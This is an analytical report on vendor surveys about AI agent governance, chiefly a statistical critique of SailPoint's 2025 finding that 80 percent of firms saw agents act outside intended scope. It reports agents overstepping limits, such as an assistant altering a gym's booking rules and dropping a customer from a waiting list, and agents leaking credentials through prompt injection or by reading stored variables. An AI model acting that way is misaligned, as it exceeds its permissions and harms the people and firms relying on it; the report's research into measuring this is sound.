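# Survey evidence on how firms control AI agents and how often agents act outside their instructions

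## What the surveys measure and how they are made

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions in other systems. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent may also look up a record, change a setting or send an email along the way, often with nobody watching. In 2025 security vendors, analyst firms and industry bodies began publishing surveys on whether firms have rules for agents, whether agents have done things nobody intended, and how many run without approval. Many of the figures come from surveys paid for by companies that sell products for the problem under study.

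Publishers define agents differently. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. *AI agents*, a report on a 2025 survey by the identity security company SailPoint, defines them more loosely as autonomous systems that perceive, decide and act to achieve specific goals within an environment. *AI at Work 2025* (2025), from Okta, another identity security company, associates agents with large language models, machine learning and programming interfaces. A bank with a rule-based fraud filter could therefore say it uses agents under SailPoint's definition, but less easily under Okta's.

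### An agent on the IT help desk

ServiceNow (2026), which sells software to corporate IT departments, announced an IT help desk agent in February 2026 that resets passwords, grants access to software, fixes network problems and hands over to a human when necessary. A firm with a few thousand employees might use such an agent on its own help desk. If an employee filed a ticket because she could not get into her email, the agent would read the ticket, find her in the staff directory, reset her account, write back and close the ticket.

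An IT helpdesk agent needs **permissions**, meaning whatever the firm's systems technically let it read, change or trigger. It has to read tickets, look up staff and reset passwords. It doesn't need to reset the finance director's account, but it can if the person who set it up gave it an administrator's role. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, and gives the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The usual remedy is "least privilege", which means giving the agent no more access than its task requires. This is hard to do with agents because nobody can list in advance every step an agent will take, and Booth and colleagues put the problem to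 the public as an open question.

A **credential** is the password, key or token that proves the agent's identity to a system and gives it access. The account behind it is a non-human identity, meaning an account used by software rather than a person. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo note in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agents and identity, that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many credentials work for anyone who holds them. An agent that reveals its credential may therefore give a stranger all the access it has, which is why surveys include a separate question about this event.

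An **agent governance policy** is a firm's written rules on who may deploy agents, what agents may access and who is responsible for them. At the help desk, it might make the head of IT support responsible for the agent and limit the agent to the accounts of ordinary staff. Permissions are set separately in the firm's systems, so a firm can have a good policy but an agent whose settings don't follow it, or tight settings and no policy. The number of firms with policies is therefore only a rough guide to how many have their agents under control.

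An **out-of-scope action** goes beyond what the agent's owner intended or allowed. Suppose a ticket reads "half of the third floor is locked out", and the agent resets forty accounts, most of which were working. The agent had permission to make every reset, so the resets might not have set off an alarm. An attacker can cause a similar result by planting instructions in a ticket, a technique called prompt injection. An agent may also pursue its goal in a way its user had not considered. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a press report of an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. If a supervisor had stopped the action in time, it would have been a near miss, which is an out-of-scope action caught before it did harm.

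Whether these cases count depends partly on a survey's wording. SailPoint asked about actions beyond an agent's "intended scope" and called them "unintended actions". The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a press release from an industry body, refers to agents that "exceed their intended permissions". The forty resets clearly fit SailPoint's wording. Whether they fit the Alliance's depends on whether a respondent takes "intended permissions" to mean what the settings allowed or what somebody meant them to allow.

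An **unsanctioned agent**, often called a shadow agent, is one that people use or build inside a firm without approval from IT or security. For example, a support technician might build an agent and let it log in with his own password, so that its actions appear in the logs as his. According to NIST, giving agents personal or company credentials has quickly become common. A security manager who reports the firm's number of unsanctioned agents in a survey is therefore partly guessing.

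The surveys and forecasts estimate four quantities: how many firms govern their agents, how many have seen agents act outside their scope (including by exposing credentials), how many agents run without approval, and how many agent projects firms cancel. The first three estimates rely on what survey respondents reported. The best-known figure for cancellations, from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025), is a forecast for the end of 2027.

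### From sponsor to headline

The sponsor of a vendor survey chooses its theme before anyone answers a question. SailPoint, which sells software for managing identities, set out to examine how firms use and govern agents, with a particular focus on "the distinct risks their identities present". It hired Dimensional Research to run the survey. Dimensional Research's *Build Thought Leadership and Capture Quality Leads*, a page for prospective clients, promises research designed to produce "compelling research data" that will bring in press coverage and sales leads.

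In *Why great PR research starts long before the data comes in*, Charlie Elmer (2026) of the survey firm Censuswide considers it normal to start from a hypothesis, but tells clients to use balanced wording and a full range of answers, and warns that audiences see through a survey built purely to validate a brand's message. Elmer also recommends questionnaires that support "the narrative and media strategy" from the beginning. This can conflict with the advice on balance, and readers of the finished survey seldom learn which took priority.

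Next, a research firm recruits and screens participants. SailPoint's survey paid a token amount to 353 "qualified participants", all with security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees. For Okta's survey, the research firm AlphaSights telephoned executives and sent the questionnaire only to those with relevant experience. Screening keeps out people who would have to guess, but it can also exclude firms that have little to do with agents, in which case the percentages describe only the remaining firms.

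A survey's sponsor may help write the questions. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts. The Alliance collected and analyzed the answers itself. The wording of the questions affects what the results can show. SailPoint asked companies which types of out-of-scope action their agents had performed and gave them a list to tick, including an option for none. It set no time period and did not ask how often the actions happened, so a firm whose agent once opened the wrong folder could tick the same box as a firm whose agents did so every day.

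One in five of SailPoint's respondents chose the "never" option, and SailPoint reported the rest as 80 percent of companies. Elmer recommends this inversion to clients because it makes a better headline. If 5 percent of people say they never do something, then 95 percent do it to some extent. The subtraction is sound as long as everyone else reported an event, but the resulting figure combines different events, some far more serious than others, and presents employees' beliefs about their firms as facts about the firms. Research companies also sell report writing. Dimensional Research's *Custom Collateral and Reports* describes the product as a "custom marketing vehicle" that clients can use to capture leads, that is, to find likely buyers. At Okta, an outside consultant analyzed the findings and the company's newsroom wrote the article.

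The press release is written last, and its headline figure and wording can differ from the questionnaire's. SailPoint (2025) opened its release by reporting that 96 percent of technology professionals view AI agents as a growing security risk. On the questionnaire, 66 percent answered yes to that question, and SailPoint added the 30 percent who chose "No, but they will be in the future". The survey also asked whether companies had governance policies specifically for AI agents, which the release described as policies "in place to secure them".

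How far a reader can correct for this depends on what the sponsor publishes. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the current rules of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, require a survey report to name the sponsor and give the exact wording of questions, how researchers recruited respondents, any payment, the dates and the weighting (adjustments that make some answers count for more than others). SailPoint's report names the sponsor and the research firm, prints questions above the charts and mentions the payment. It omits the fieldwork dates, the source of the list of people invited and any information on weighting.

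### The margin of error

Readers who know election polls will look for a margin of error. For a percentage, the standard formula at the 95 percent confidence level is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share in a random sample and the share in the whole population. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range that would contain the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

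For p = 0.80 and n = 353, p(1 − p) is 0.16. Dividing by 353 gives 0.000453, the square root of that is 0.0213, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.042. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 76 to 84 percent.

That calculation holds only for random samples. In a probability sample, researchers pick at random from a list that covers all or almost all of the population, such as every residential address in a country (AAPOR 2022). An opt-in panel consists of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for payment, and no one knows how likely any given person was to end up in it. The formula accounts only for the error that comes from random selection. Suppose that half of all firms had seen an out-of-scope action, and that those firms were four times as likely to answer the survey as the others. The survey would then find that 80 percent of firms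 had seen one, and the result would be the same with a hundred times as many respondents and a margin of error of less than half a point.

AAPOR (2016) cautions that the classical margin of error is often too small even for surveys that start from a random draw, because some people do not respond and researchers weight the answers of those who do. AAPOR's position on opt-in samples has changed. At the association's conference, survey researcher Langer (2026) quoted its statement that a margin of sampling error for such a sample "is misleading". Since 2015 its code has allowed measures of precision for non-random samples, provided that researchers describe the statistical model behind them and how they checked its assumptions. A vendor's survey that reports only "plus or minus 4 points" does not meet that condition.

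### Share of firms and rate per action

The problem most likely to mislead readers would remain even with a perfect random sample. "Eighty percent of firms have seen an unintended action" describes firms, but it is easy to misread as meaning that agents go wrong most of the time.

If each action has a probability r of going out of scope, and a firm's agents take N actions, the chance of at least one out-of-scope action is 1 − (1 − r)^N. If one action in 10,000 goes out of scope and the agents take 20,000 actions, the chance that all of them stay in scope is 0.9999^20,000, or about 0.135, so the chance of at least one out-of-scope action is about 86 percent. The help desk agent would take 20,000 actions in fifty working days if it handled a hundred tickets a day with four actions per ticket. About 86 percent of such firms could therefore truthfully report in a survey that their agents had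 acted out of scope, even though 99.99 percent of actions stayed in scope.

The calculation also works in reverse, and the results show how little the share of firms reveals about the agents.

| Actions taken by each firm's agents | Chance of at least one event if 1 action in 10,000 goes out of scope | Rate per action at which 80 percent of firms would see an event |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10 percent | 1 in 620 |
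| 20,000 | about 86 percent | 1 in 12,400 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100 percent | 1 in 620,000 |

A reported share of 80 percent is consistent with agents that differ a thousandfold in reliability. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many actions the agents took, or at least how many events there were and over what period. The table also implies that large firms with many agents should report more events than small firms, even if their agents are no less reliable. When a question is about whether something has *ever* happened, a firm where it has happened once should answer yes in every later survey, so the share tends to rise from year to year even if the agents don't change.

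The formula treats every action as independent of the others, but in a real firm one badly set permission can produce a hundred out-of-scope actions in an afternoon. When actions cluster like this, fewer firms are affected at the same average rate. Firms also report only what they notice. If the firm in the example catches half of its out-of-scope actions, its chance of having something to report falls from 86 to 63 percent. A low rate per action is also only partly reassuring, because actions differ so much in the harm they can do. The third floor lost a morning to the forty needless resets, while a single administrator's credential in the wrong hands could do the firm far more damage.

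## The SailPoint survey of May 2025: 80 percent of firms report unintended actions

The 80 percent in those calculations comes from a survey that SailPoint published on May 28, 2025. Trade publications, and later the consultancy McKinsey, repeated the figure. It is based on a single question with nine possible answers, and its meaning depends on how people understood the question and who answered it.

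### The respondents

Dimensional Research invited IT professionals who worked on AI, security, identity management, compliance or operations, and 353 of them completed an online questionnaire. According to SailPoint, 42 percent of respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, 23 percent at companies with 5,000 to 10,000, and 35 percent at companies with 1,000 to 5,000. Just over half were managers or directors, 18 percent were executives and 29 percent were ordinary team members. No industry supplied more than 19 percent of the sample. Participants came from five continents, but SailPoint gives no further detail on geography.

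All respondents had security responsibilities of some kind, usually alongside other duties. Asked which areas they were responsible for, 77 percent named IT and cloud operations, 68 percent security, 65 percent identity management and 65 percent AI. Some of the third or so who did not name AI probably knew their company's agents well anyway, but others may have relied on what colleagues had told them.

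The percentages are shares of respondents, although SailPoint presents many of them as shares of companies. SailPoint does not state that each respondent came from a different company. If three managers at one bank reported the same unintended action, the results would count the bank as three companies.

SailPoint's report doesn't give the source of the invitation list, but Dimensional Research keeps a register of volunteers. Its sign-up page, *participate in technology market research*, invites anyone who works with business technology to join, and says that a web survey may pay a gift certificate, a copy of the final report or a chance to win a prize. Rewards can attract people who don't have the job they claim to have. In an old post on the firm's blog, Diane Hagglund passed on a claim that more than 40 percent of online IT panels contained people who did not really work in IT. She thought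 the pay gave people a strong motive to misrepresent their skills, and argued that a specialist firm like Dimensional Research could catch them. That may be true, but the post was also promoting the firm. SailPoint's report describes no checks on who the respondents were or how carefully they answered, and it has no general statement of the survey's limitations, though AAPOR asks researchers to include both.

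Impostors would distort the smaller percentages much more than the headline figure of 80 percent. Suppose one respondent in ten was an impostor who ticked every mishap on the list. Among the genuine respondents, the share reporting any unintended action would be (80 − 10)/90, or 78 percent. The share whose agents had ordered something outside their scope would fall from the published 16 percent to (16 − 10)/90, or about 7 percent.

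SailPoint defines an agent loosely enough to include a rule-based fraud filter, which affects the first number in the report. When asked whether their company was using "any applications that utilize AI agents", 82 percent of respondents said yes, 13 percent said no and 5 percent did not know. A company that had bought a customer service package with a built-in agent could say yes without having set one up. Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse* (2026) reports that SailPoint's later research found agents in production at 79 percent of enterprises. Agent use among large companies is unlikely to have fallen by then. The figure is probably lower because "in production" is a stricter test than using an application that contains an agent.

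The printed definition comes with a note that agents often require several machine identities. If respondents saw this note too, it gave them the answer to a later question, where 64 percent said agents typically need more than one identity.

### The question behind the 80 percent

The question on out-of-scope actions began "What type of actions have your company's AI agents performed" and ended with the words "that were beyond its intended scope?" SailPoint published these answers:

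| Answer | Percent |
|---|---|
| Accessed unintended systems (applications, services, etc.) | 39 |
| Accessed inappropriate data (privileged, sensitive, financial, etc.) | 33 |
| Allowed inappropriate data to be downloaded | 32 |
| Shared inappropriate data | 31 |
| Utilized the internet | 26 |
| Revealed access credentials | 23 |
| Ordered something (supply chain, got phished, etc.) | 16 |
| Other | 4 |
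| Our AI agents have never performed an unintended action | 20 |

The headline figure of 80 percent is 100 minus the figure in the last row. The percentages for the eight kinds of action add up to 204, so respondents could evidently choose more than one. Those who chose any chose about two and a half on average (204 divided by 80).

A single incident can account for several of these ticks. Suppose an employee asks the help desk agent for a list of printers, and the agent searches the personnel system by mistake and attaches a spreadsheet of salaries to its reply. It has accessed an unintended system, accessed inappropriate data, shared that data and allowed the employee to download it, so the firm would tick four boxes for one reply. This may partly explain why the top four percentages are so close, although people ticking boxes without much thought would produce a similar pattern.

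The 80 percent figure gives equal weight to an agent that looked something up on the web when its owner expected it to use only internal documents and an agent that gave away a password. SailPoint worried that internet use brings unverified information into an agent's answers, which is a reasonable concern but a much smaller one than a data leak.

The table puts some limits on how many of the reports could be trivial. At most 26 percent of respondents ticked only internet use and at most 4 percent ticked only "other", so at least 50 percent must have ticked at least one of the six remaining items. The range is much wider for the three items in which information reached someone who should not have had it (downloads, sharing and credentials). At least 32 percent of respondents ticked one or more of these, because 32 percent ticked downloads, but the share could be as high as 80 percent. SailPoint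 could narrow this range by publishing how many respondents ticked each combination of answers.

The wording of the question encourages people to report something, because SailPoint asked what type of out-of-scope actions agents had performed without first asking whether there were any. The "never" option is also stricter than the question, since it denies any "unintended action", not just actions beyond an agent's scope. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, SailPoint gives "application failures, alert storms, etc." as examples of unintended actions, so a respondent whose agent had once crashed could not honestly tick "never", even if the agent had stayed within its scope. Few people seem to have had this problem, since their natural choice was "other", and only 4 percent ticked it.

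The checklist probably had the opposite effect. In 2018 Pew Research Center ran an experiment with 4,581 American adults. Half ticked unpleasant experiences on a list, and the other half answered yes or no to each one. The yes-or-no group reported all twelve experiences more often, by an average of 8 percentage points. For example, 52 percent of them said a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, compared with 36 percent of the checklist group. Pew considered the higher figures more accurate, because people are more likely to leave out a misfortune than to invent one. The ranking of the experiences barely changed.

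If IT staff treat checklists the same way Pew's participants did, SailPoint's percentages for individual items are too low, and the order of the items is more reliable than the percentages. But Pew's participants were describing their own lives and families, while SailPoint's were describing their employer's software, where it is easier to guess. The report contains a small sign of guessing, since 16 percent of respondents said an agent had ordered something outside its scope, but only 15 percent said their company's supply chain team used agents at all. The two numbers don't necessarily conflict, because other teams buy things too and SailPoint's examples for this item include falling for a phishing message. Still, 16 percent looks high for the spring of 2025.

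### People who did not know

The chart for the question about unintended actions shows no "I don't know" option, so respondents who did not know what their company's agents had done had to guess, answer "never" or skip the question. SailPoint does not report how many skipped it. On other questions that offered "I don't know", 10 percent of respondents did not know whether agents would have access to sensitive information, and 14 percent did not know whether their company could track every piece of data an agent accesses.

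The possible effect is moderate. Suppose 12 percent of respondents would have chosen "I don't know". If they all guessed that something had happened, only 68 percent actually knew of an unintended action. If they all ticked "never", the 80 percent figure is still correct, but only 8 percent were confident that their agents had taken no unintended actions.

Even a confident answer of "never" is hard to justify, because only 52 percent of respondents said that their company could track and audit all the data its agents access. Another 34 percent said it could not, and the rest did not know. Respondents need to remember only one incident to report an unintended action, but they need fairly complete records to rule one out, so in practice "never" means that they know of none.

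### 80 percent of whom?

SailPoint does not report which group of respondents it used to calculate each percentage. It is therefore unclear whether the figures on what agents had done include the 13 percent of respondents who said that their company did not use agents.

If everyone answered, the respondents without agents could truthfully tick only "never". Assuming that the 5 percent who were unsure about agent use did the same, all the reports came from the 82 percent who used agents, and the share of users with an event is

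80 / 82 = 0.976, or about 98 percent.

The 20 percent who ticked "never" would then consist of 13 percent without agents, 5 percent who were unsure and only 2 percent whose companies used agents and had seen nothing go wrong. Almost every company using agents could have had trouble, since even a very low rate per action can affect nearly all firms that use agents heavily. But that would be a much more dramatic finding than the one SailPoint announced.

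If only people at companies with agents answered, then 80 percent of users had an event, and the share of all firms in the sample is

0.82 × 0.80 = 0.656, or about 66 percent.

SailPoint seems to have restricted at least one other question in this way. When it asked which teams were using agents, only 2 percent said their agents were not deployed yet. If the 13 percent without agents had been included, far more respondents would probably have chosen that answer.

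SailPoint's *AI agents are driving growth*, an undated campaign page on one of the company's development sites, provides better evidence. It repeats the report's 80 percent but gives lower figures, as percentages "of responders", for three of the individual actions.

| Action | Report | Campaign page | Campaign page ÷ report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed access credentials | 23 percent | 19.4 percent | 0.84 |
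| Shared inappropriate data | 31 percent | 26.7 percent | 0.86 |
| Allowed inappropriate data to be downloaded | 32 percent | 27.8 percent | 0.87 |

The report's figures are whole numbers, so each ratio is slightly uncertain, but about 0.86 fits all three. The simplest explanation is that on the campaign page SailPoint divided the number of people who gave each answer by everyone who took the survey, and in the report it divided the same numbers by about 86 percent of them. That is close to the 87 percent who remain after removing respondents who said their company did not use agents, so the question probably went to everyone else, including those who were unsure.

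On this reading, about 69 percent of all respondents (0.86 × 0.80) reported an unintended action, roughly 14 percent were not asked the question, and 17 percent ticked "never".

This is an inference from three pairs of numbers, and the 19.4 percent figure does not match any whole number of people out of 353, since 68 would be 19.3 percent and 69 would be 19.5. The campaign page may use a slightly different set of responses, perhaps from before a final round of cleaning. A total of 356 or 360 would produce all three of its figures. Either way, the ratio stays near 0.86, and the 80 percent most likely describes companies that use agents. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reported it as 80 percent of "organizations", as SailPoint had.

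It is also unclear whether SailPoint's claim that 98 percent of organizations plan to expand their use of agents is based on all respondents or only on those already using agents. The company subtracted from 100 the 2 percent who said that none of their teams would deploy new agent software in the next 12 months. If the base is all respondents, almost every company without agents intended to start using them within a year; otherwise, the figure doesn't cover those companies.

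### From "unintended" to "unauthorized"

SailPoint's table does not support its key finding that 80 percent of respondents revealed unintended actions "of accessing and sharing inappropriate data". Thirty-three percent reported that agents had accessed inappropriate data and 31 percent that agents had shared it, so at most 31 percent can have reported both. The 80 percent also includes respondents who ticked only internet use, an unexpected order or access to the wrong application.

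The adjective also changed, from "unintended systems" in the option respondents ticked to "unauthorized systems or resources" in SailPoint's press release. In TechRadar's *How businesses can stop their AI agents from running amok*, SailPoint's chief executive wrote that 80 percent of organizations had reported "unauthorized actions". "Unauthorized" suggests that an agent broke a rule or got past a control. The help desk agent's forty resets were unintended, but its permissions covered every one. A company can fix that problem by tightening permissions, while an agent that gets past a control calls for a different remedy, and respondents did not report which problem they had. Help Net Security's *As AI grows smarter, your identity security must too*, an article written in SailPoint's voice, gives a higher figure, with "nearly 9 out of 10 companies" reporting unintended actions.

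### Growing risk, sensitive data and access governance

SailPoint's best-known figure after the 80 percent is that 96 percent of technology professionals see agents as a growing security risk. That total includes the 30 percent who answered "No, but they will be in the future", so SailPoint attributed to them a view they had rejected. The only other negative answer was "No, and this won't change in the future", which required an open-ended prediction and was chosen by 4 percent. Respondents who thought the risk was serious but stable, or who had no opinion about the future, had no good option.

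Respondents can also easily agree that a risk is "growing." When a company goes from two agents to twenty, its risk from agents grows even if each one is very safe. The question does not measure whether respondents consider the risk large, or larger than the benefit.

SailPoint reported this figure inconsistently. The report's key findings and the campaign page give only the 66 percent who answered "yes", while the press release opens with 96 percent. On its download page, the company says 96 percent of "tech leaders" agree that agents are a growing threat, although 29 percent of the respondents were team members. CFO Dive wrote that about two-thirds of "IT executives" saw an immediate risk, but only 18 percent of the sample were executives.

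SailPoint's summary of the sensitive data result strays further from the question asked. The question was "In your experience, will AI agents have access to sensitive company information?", and 53 percent answered yes, 37 percent no and 10 percent that they did not know. "Will have" could refer to access today, access next year or access that agents have by their nature. In the key findings, SailPoint wrote that 53 percent "acknowledge AI agents are accessing sensitive information". In the body of the report, it wrote that 53 percent of AI agents access such data. The survey cannot produce a percentage of agents, because each company gave one answer regardless of how many agents it had.

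The report adds that 58 percent of "those AI agents" access sensitive information daily. If this means 58 percent of the people who answered yes, the share of all respondents is 0.58 × 0.53, or about 31 percent. But SailPoint's executive summary states that over half of companies report daily access, and a heading on the campaign page reads "Most AI agents access sensitive information daily". A later campaign page, SailPoint's *The Agentic Workforce*, puts the share of active agents that access sensitive data at 97 percent, without a source. This figure doesn't show a rise from the earlier 53 percent, because it is a share of agents, while the 53 percent measures people's expectations.

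SailPoint, which sells access governance products, also reported unanimous agreement that access governance is "essential" to managing the risks of agents. Access governance means control over who and what may use a company's systems. Respondents rated its importance on a five-step scale. Sixty-two percent chose "extremely important", 38 percent chose "important" or "somewhat important", and nobody chose "low importance" or "not at all important". SailPoint counted the top three steps as "essential", although "somewhat important" ordinarily means something much weaker. On a yes-or-no question in the same survey, 8 percent said that governing agents was not critical to enterprise security.

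A less prominent sentence in the report misrepresents its data more than any of these headlines. SailPoint asked what makes agentic AI a security risk, and 38 percent ticked "Can be used by an internal bad actor". The text says that 38 percent "reported incidents" in which security information reached internal bad actors, although the respondents had named something that could happen. Similarly, 60 percent ticked "accesses privileged data" as a reason why agents are risky, but the Help Net Security article says that 60 percent of organizations "have had agents access privileged data". A reader who saw only the text would take both numbers for counts of events.

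### The case for the survey

Readers can find these problems because SailPoint published the question, the answer options and the percentages for almost every result, including results that contradict the report's own summary. SailPoint could have hidden the 30 percent who answered "No, but they will be" by leaving out the chart.

The survey also reached suitable people, since few employees outside IT could say what a company's agents have done. Of the respondents, 71 percent said that IT had been told about all the data agents can access, while only 34 percent said the same of executives. The main reason to doubt the IT staff's answers is that they have interests of their own. They may not want to admit failures at their own employer, although Dimensional Research promises participants anonymity, which should help. They may also hope that alarming results will bring a larger security budget.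 The survey results don't show which motive was stronger.

The restriction to large companies makes the 80 percent figure more plausible, because their agents tend to take more actions. In this sample, 52 percent of respondents said that their IT team used agents, 46 percent named customer service and 44 percent named the support desk. With agents in that many departments, a firm could easily have had the one unintended action needed to count toward the figure. The figure should not be applied to small firms, which the survey left out.

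The survey also shows that IT staff were already reporting unintended actions in the spring of 2025, before most of the surveys on the subject. It is less useful as the start of a trend, because its question covers all the time a company has used agents. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that a 2026 survey by Salt Labs got 49.8 percent, but that survey asked about confirmed or suspected actions in the past 12 months. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that agents improved.

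The survey found that about four in five IT and security staff who answered for large companies with agents believed an agent had, at least once, done something its owner did not intend. That is a weaker claim than "80 percent of companies have experienced unauthorized actions", but it still justifies some precautions. Even if half of the respondents who reported inappropriate data sharing were mistaken, about 15 percent would have seen a genuine case, and a company deciding whether to limit its agents' permissions would be unwise to ignore that risk.

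## Reports of agents revealing credentials

Twenty-three percent of SailPoint's respondents selected "Revealed access credentials", potentially the most damaging action on the list. That is roughly 70 people, if SailPoint excluded respondents whose companies had no agents.

### "Revealed", "coaxed" and "tricked"

SailPoint wrote in the body of its report that agents "were coaxed into revealing" credentials, and in the executive summary that some had been "coerced". In its press release, SailPoint said 23 percent of respondents reported that their agents "have been tricked". All three verbs imply that somebody manipulated the agent, but none of them appeared in the option that respondents ticked. The only suggestion of deception on the list was "got phished", an example under a different option, about ordering something.

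A firm could tick the box for revealed credentials after very different events at its help desk. An outsider might hide instructions in a ticket that make the agent send its access token to an outside address. The agent might email a supplier a log file nobody asked for, with the token in it. An employee might persuade the agent to give him a password he has no right to. A technician who is allowed to see the token might ask why a login failed, and the agent might print the token on her screen. The first event is an emergency, while the last is careless and may harm nobody. SailPoint published no follow-up question on who received the credentials or how they got them.

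Agents have leaked sensitive information both through manipulation and by accident. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes a safer way for agents to log in, lists a case in which an attacker's text in a proposed code change led several coding agents to leak secrets. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent at Together AI, which runs AI models for other companies, put a credential in a public code repository without being tricked, and that an intruder used it to download samples of customers' prompts. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine review, so it read through the computer's stored variables instead and leaked live passwords. Security managers at all of these firms could truthfully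 report in a survey that an agent had revealed credentials, but only those in the first case could say that it had been tricked into doing so.

Another answer in the survey gives reason to doubt that the agents were "tricked". When SailPoint asked what makes agents a security risk, only 29 percent chose "Can be hacked by external entity", the lowest figure for any reason listed. More would probably have chosen it if nearly a quarter of respondents had seen attackers trick their agents.

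### Careless and mistaken answers

Rare events are hard to measure with a tick box, because the people who have not seen one far outnumber those who have. Suppose that agents had revealed credentials at 10 percent of firms, that the respondents from those firms all ticked the box, and that 15 percent of the other respondents ticked it by mistake. The survey would report

0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.235, or 23.5 percent,

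which is almost exactly SailPoint's figure. Among 300 respondents, 30 would be right and about 40 wrong. More than half of the reports would be false, even though 85 percent of the people with nothing to report had answered correctly.

A respondent could tick the box wrongly without lying, for example by remembering a key that a developer leaked, counting a security test, or clicking through the questionnaire to get the reward. If a share f of respondents at unaffected firms tick the box, and all respondents at affected firms do, the true share of affected firms is (0.23 − f)/(1 − f).

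| Unaffected respondents who tick the box wrongly | True share of firms if the survey reports 23 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 23 percent |
| 5 percent | 19 percent |
| 10 percent | 14 percent |
| 15 percent | 9 percent |
| 20 percent | 4 percent |

Nobody knows f for this survey, but purely random ticking can explain only part of the credentials figure. People who tick at random should tick each option about equally often, and only 16 percent of respondents ticked the option about ordering something. Random ticks can therefore account for at most 16 percent of respondents on the credentials option, which would leave a true share of about 8 percent. Misunderstandings specific to credentials could make the true share lower.

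On the other hand, leaks that firms never noticed lower the figure. If only half of the affected firms knew about their leak, and 5 percent of respondents at unaffected firms wrongly reported one, a true share of 40 percent would also produce SailPoint's 23 percent. Many firms would struggle to notice a leak by an agent. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, reports a January 2026 survey of IT and security professionals in which 68 percent could not very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Somebody at such a firm may know that a password leaked without knowing whether an agent leaked it.

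### Workers who share passwords, and leaks that "could" happen

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* includes a figure that is easy to confuse with SailPoint's. In March 2026, it asked 492 knowledge workers what they had "entered, uploaded, or shared" with an AI tool or agent in the past six months, and 16% selected login credentials and passwords. This figure counts people who gave credentials to software, which may have been a chatbot that cannot take actions.

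The answer also covers both a worker who pasted a database password into a chatbot to fix an error and one who gave an approved agent the login it needed for its job. Okta acknowledges that sharing data with AI tools is not inherently bad and often makes people more productive. Just over half of the sample used unapproved tools, and more than 20 percent of those workers had shared credentials. That implies about 12 percent or less for the rest, so some people who follow the rules share credentials too.

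The 16 percent is a share of workers who use AI, so it cannot be compared with a share of firms. If each such worker has a 16 percent chance of having shared a credential, the chance that at least one of twenty colleagues has done so is 1 − 0.84^20, or about 97 percent. By this estimate, nearly every large firm has had a worker share a credential with an AI tool, but many of those firms may never have had an agent reveal one. An agent can, however, later reveal a password that a worker gave it.

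The other figure measures what respondents believe could happen. The Cloud Security Alliance ran its January survey for Aembit, which sells access management for agents. Aembit paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire. Of the 228 respondents, 81 percent agreed that prompt manipulation "could" cause an agent to reveal credentials or tokens. Baron reports that 48 percent agreed somewhat and 33 percent agreed strongly.

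Anyone who has read about prompt injection should agree with that statement, even if their firm uses no agents, as 18 percent of respondents reported. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, kept the word "could" but opened its paragraph on these answers with "Risk is already visible." A hurried reader could easily conclude that 81 percent of firms had seen a leak.

In the same survey, a third of respondents did not know how often their firm replaced its agents' credentials, and 9 percent said rarely or never. Replacing credentials often limits the harm a leak can do, because a stolen password generally works until somebody changes it.

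### Counting leaked secrets

Several companies and research groups have searched public files for leaked credentials, which security people call "secrets", and counted them. Most of the companies sell tools for finding or preventing leaks, so they benefit from high counts, as SailPoint does, but their counts do not depend on anyone's memory.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports the largest count, 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. The company monitors commits, or saved changes to code, on the public part of the code-hosting site GitHub. Its software looks for text in the known formats of keys and tokens, uses machine learning to recognize passwords with no fixed format, and filters out likely false alarms. The 2025 total mostly reflects people's activity rather than agents', since GitHub had nearly 23 million active developers, many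 of whom used no agent.

GitGuardian reports that 3.2 percent of commits naming Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. But from April onward the Claude Code commits were about twice as long on average, so the rate per line of code was probably similar. Leaks in Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same rate as in commits by people alone.

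The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. The yearly rate of 3.2 percent means at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is higher than the rate in any month, and a yearly average cannot exceed the highest monthly rate. GitGuardian presumably calculated the two figures in different ways, but it does not explain the difference. The trend over the year is safer to use than the claim that Claude Code doubles the rate of leaks.

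A human made the final commit in each of these co-authored cases, so the leak rate describes developers and agents working together. GitGuardian concludes that leaked secrets "ultimately reflect human decisions". That conclusion is reasonable for developers who read each change before saving it, but less convincing for those who accept whatever the agent writes. Commits that agents make under their own accounts would be better evidence of what agents do. GitGuardian has a separate category for these, but its published comparison uses the co-authored commits.

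Developer error accounts for a larger share of another GitGuardian count. The company found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Of these, 2,117 still worked when the company found them. Developers who follow popular setup guides put keys directly into these files, so they can leak a key before the agent has done anything.

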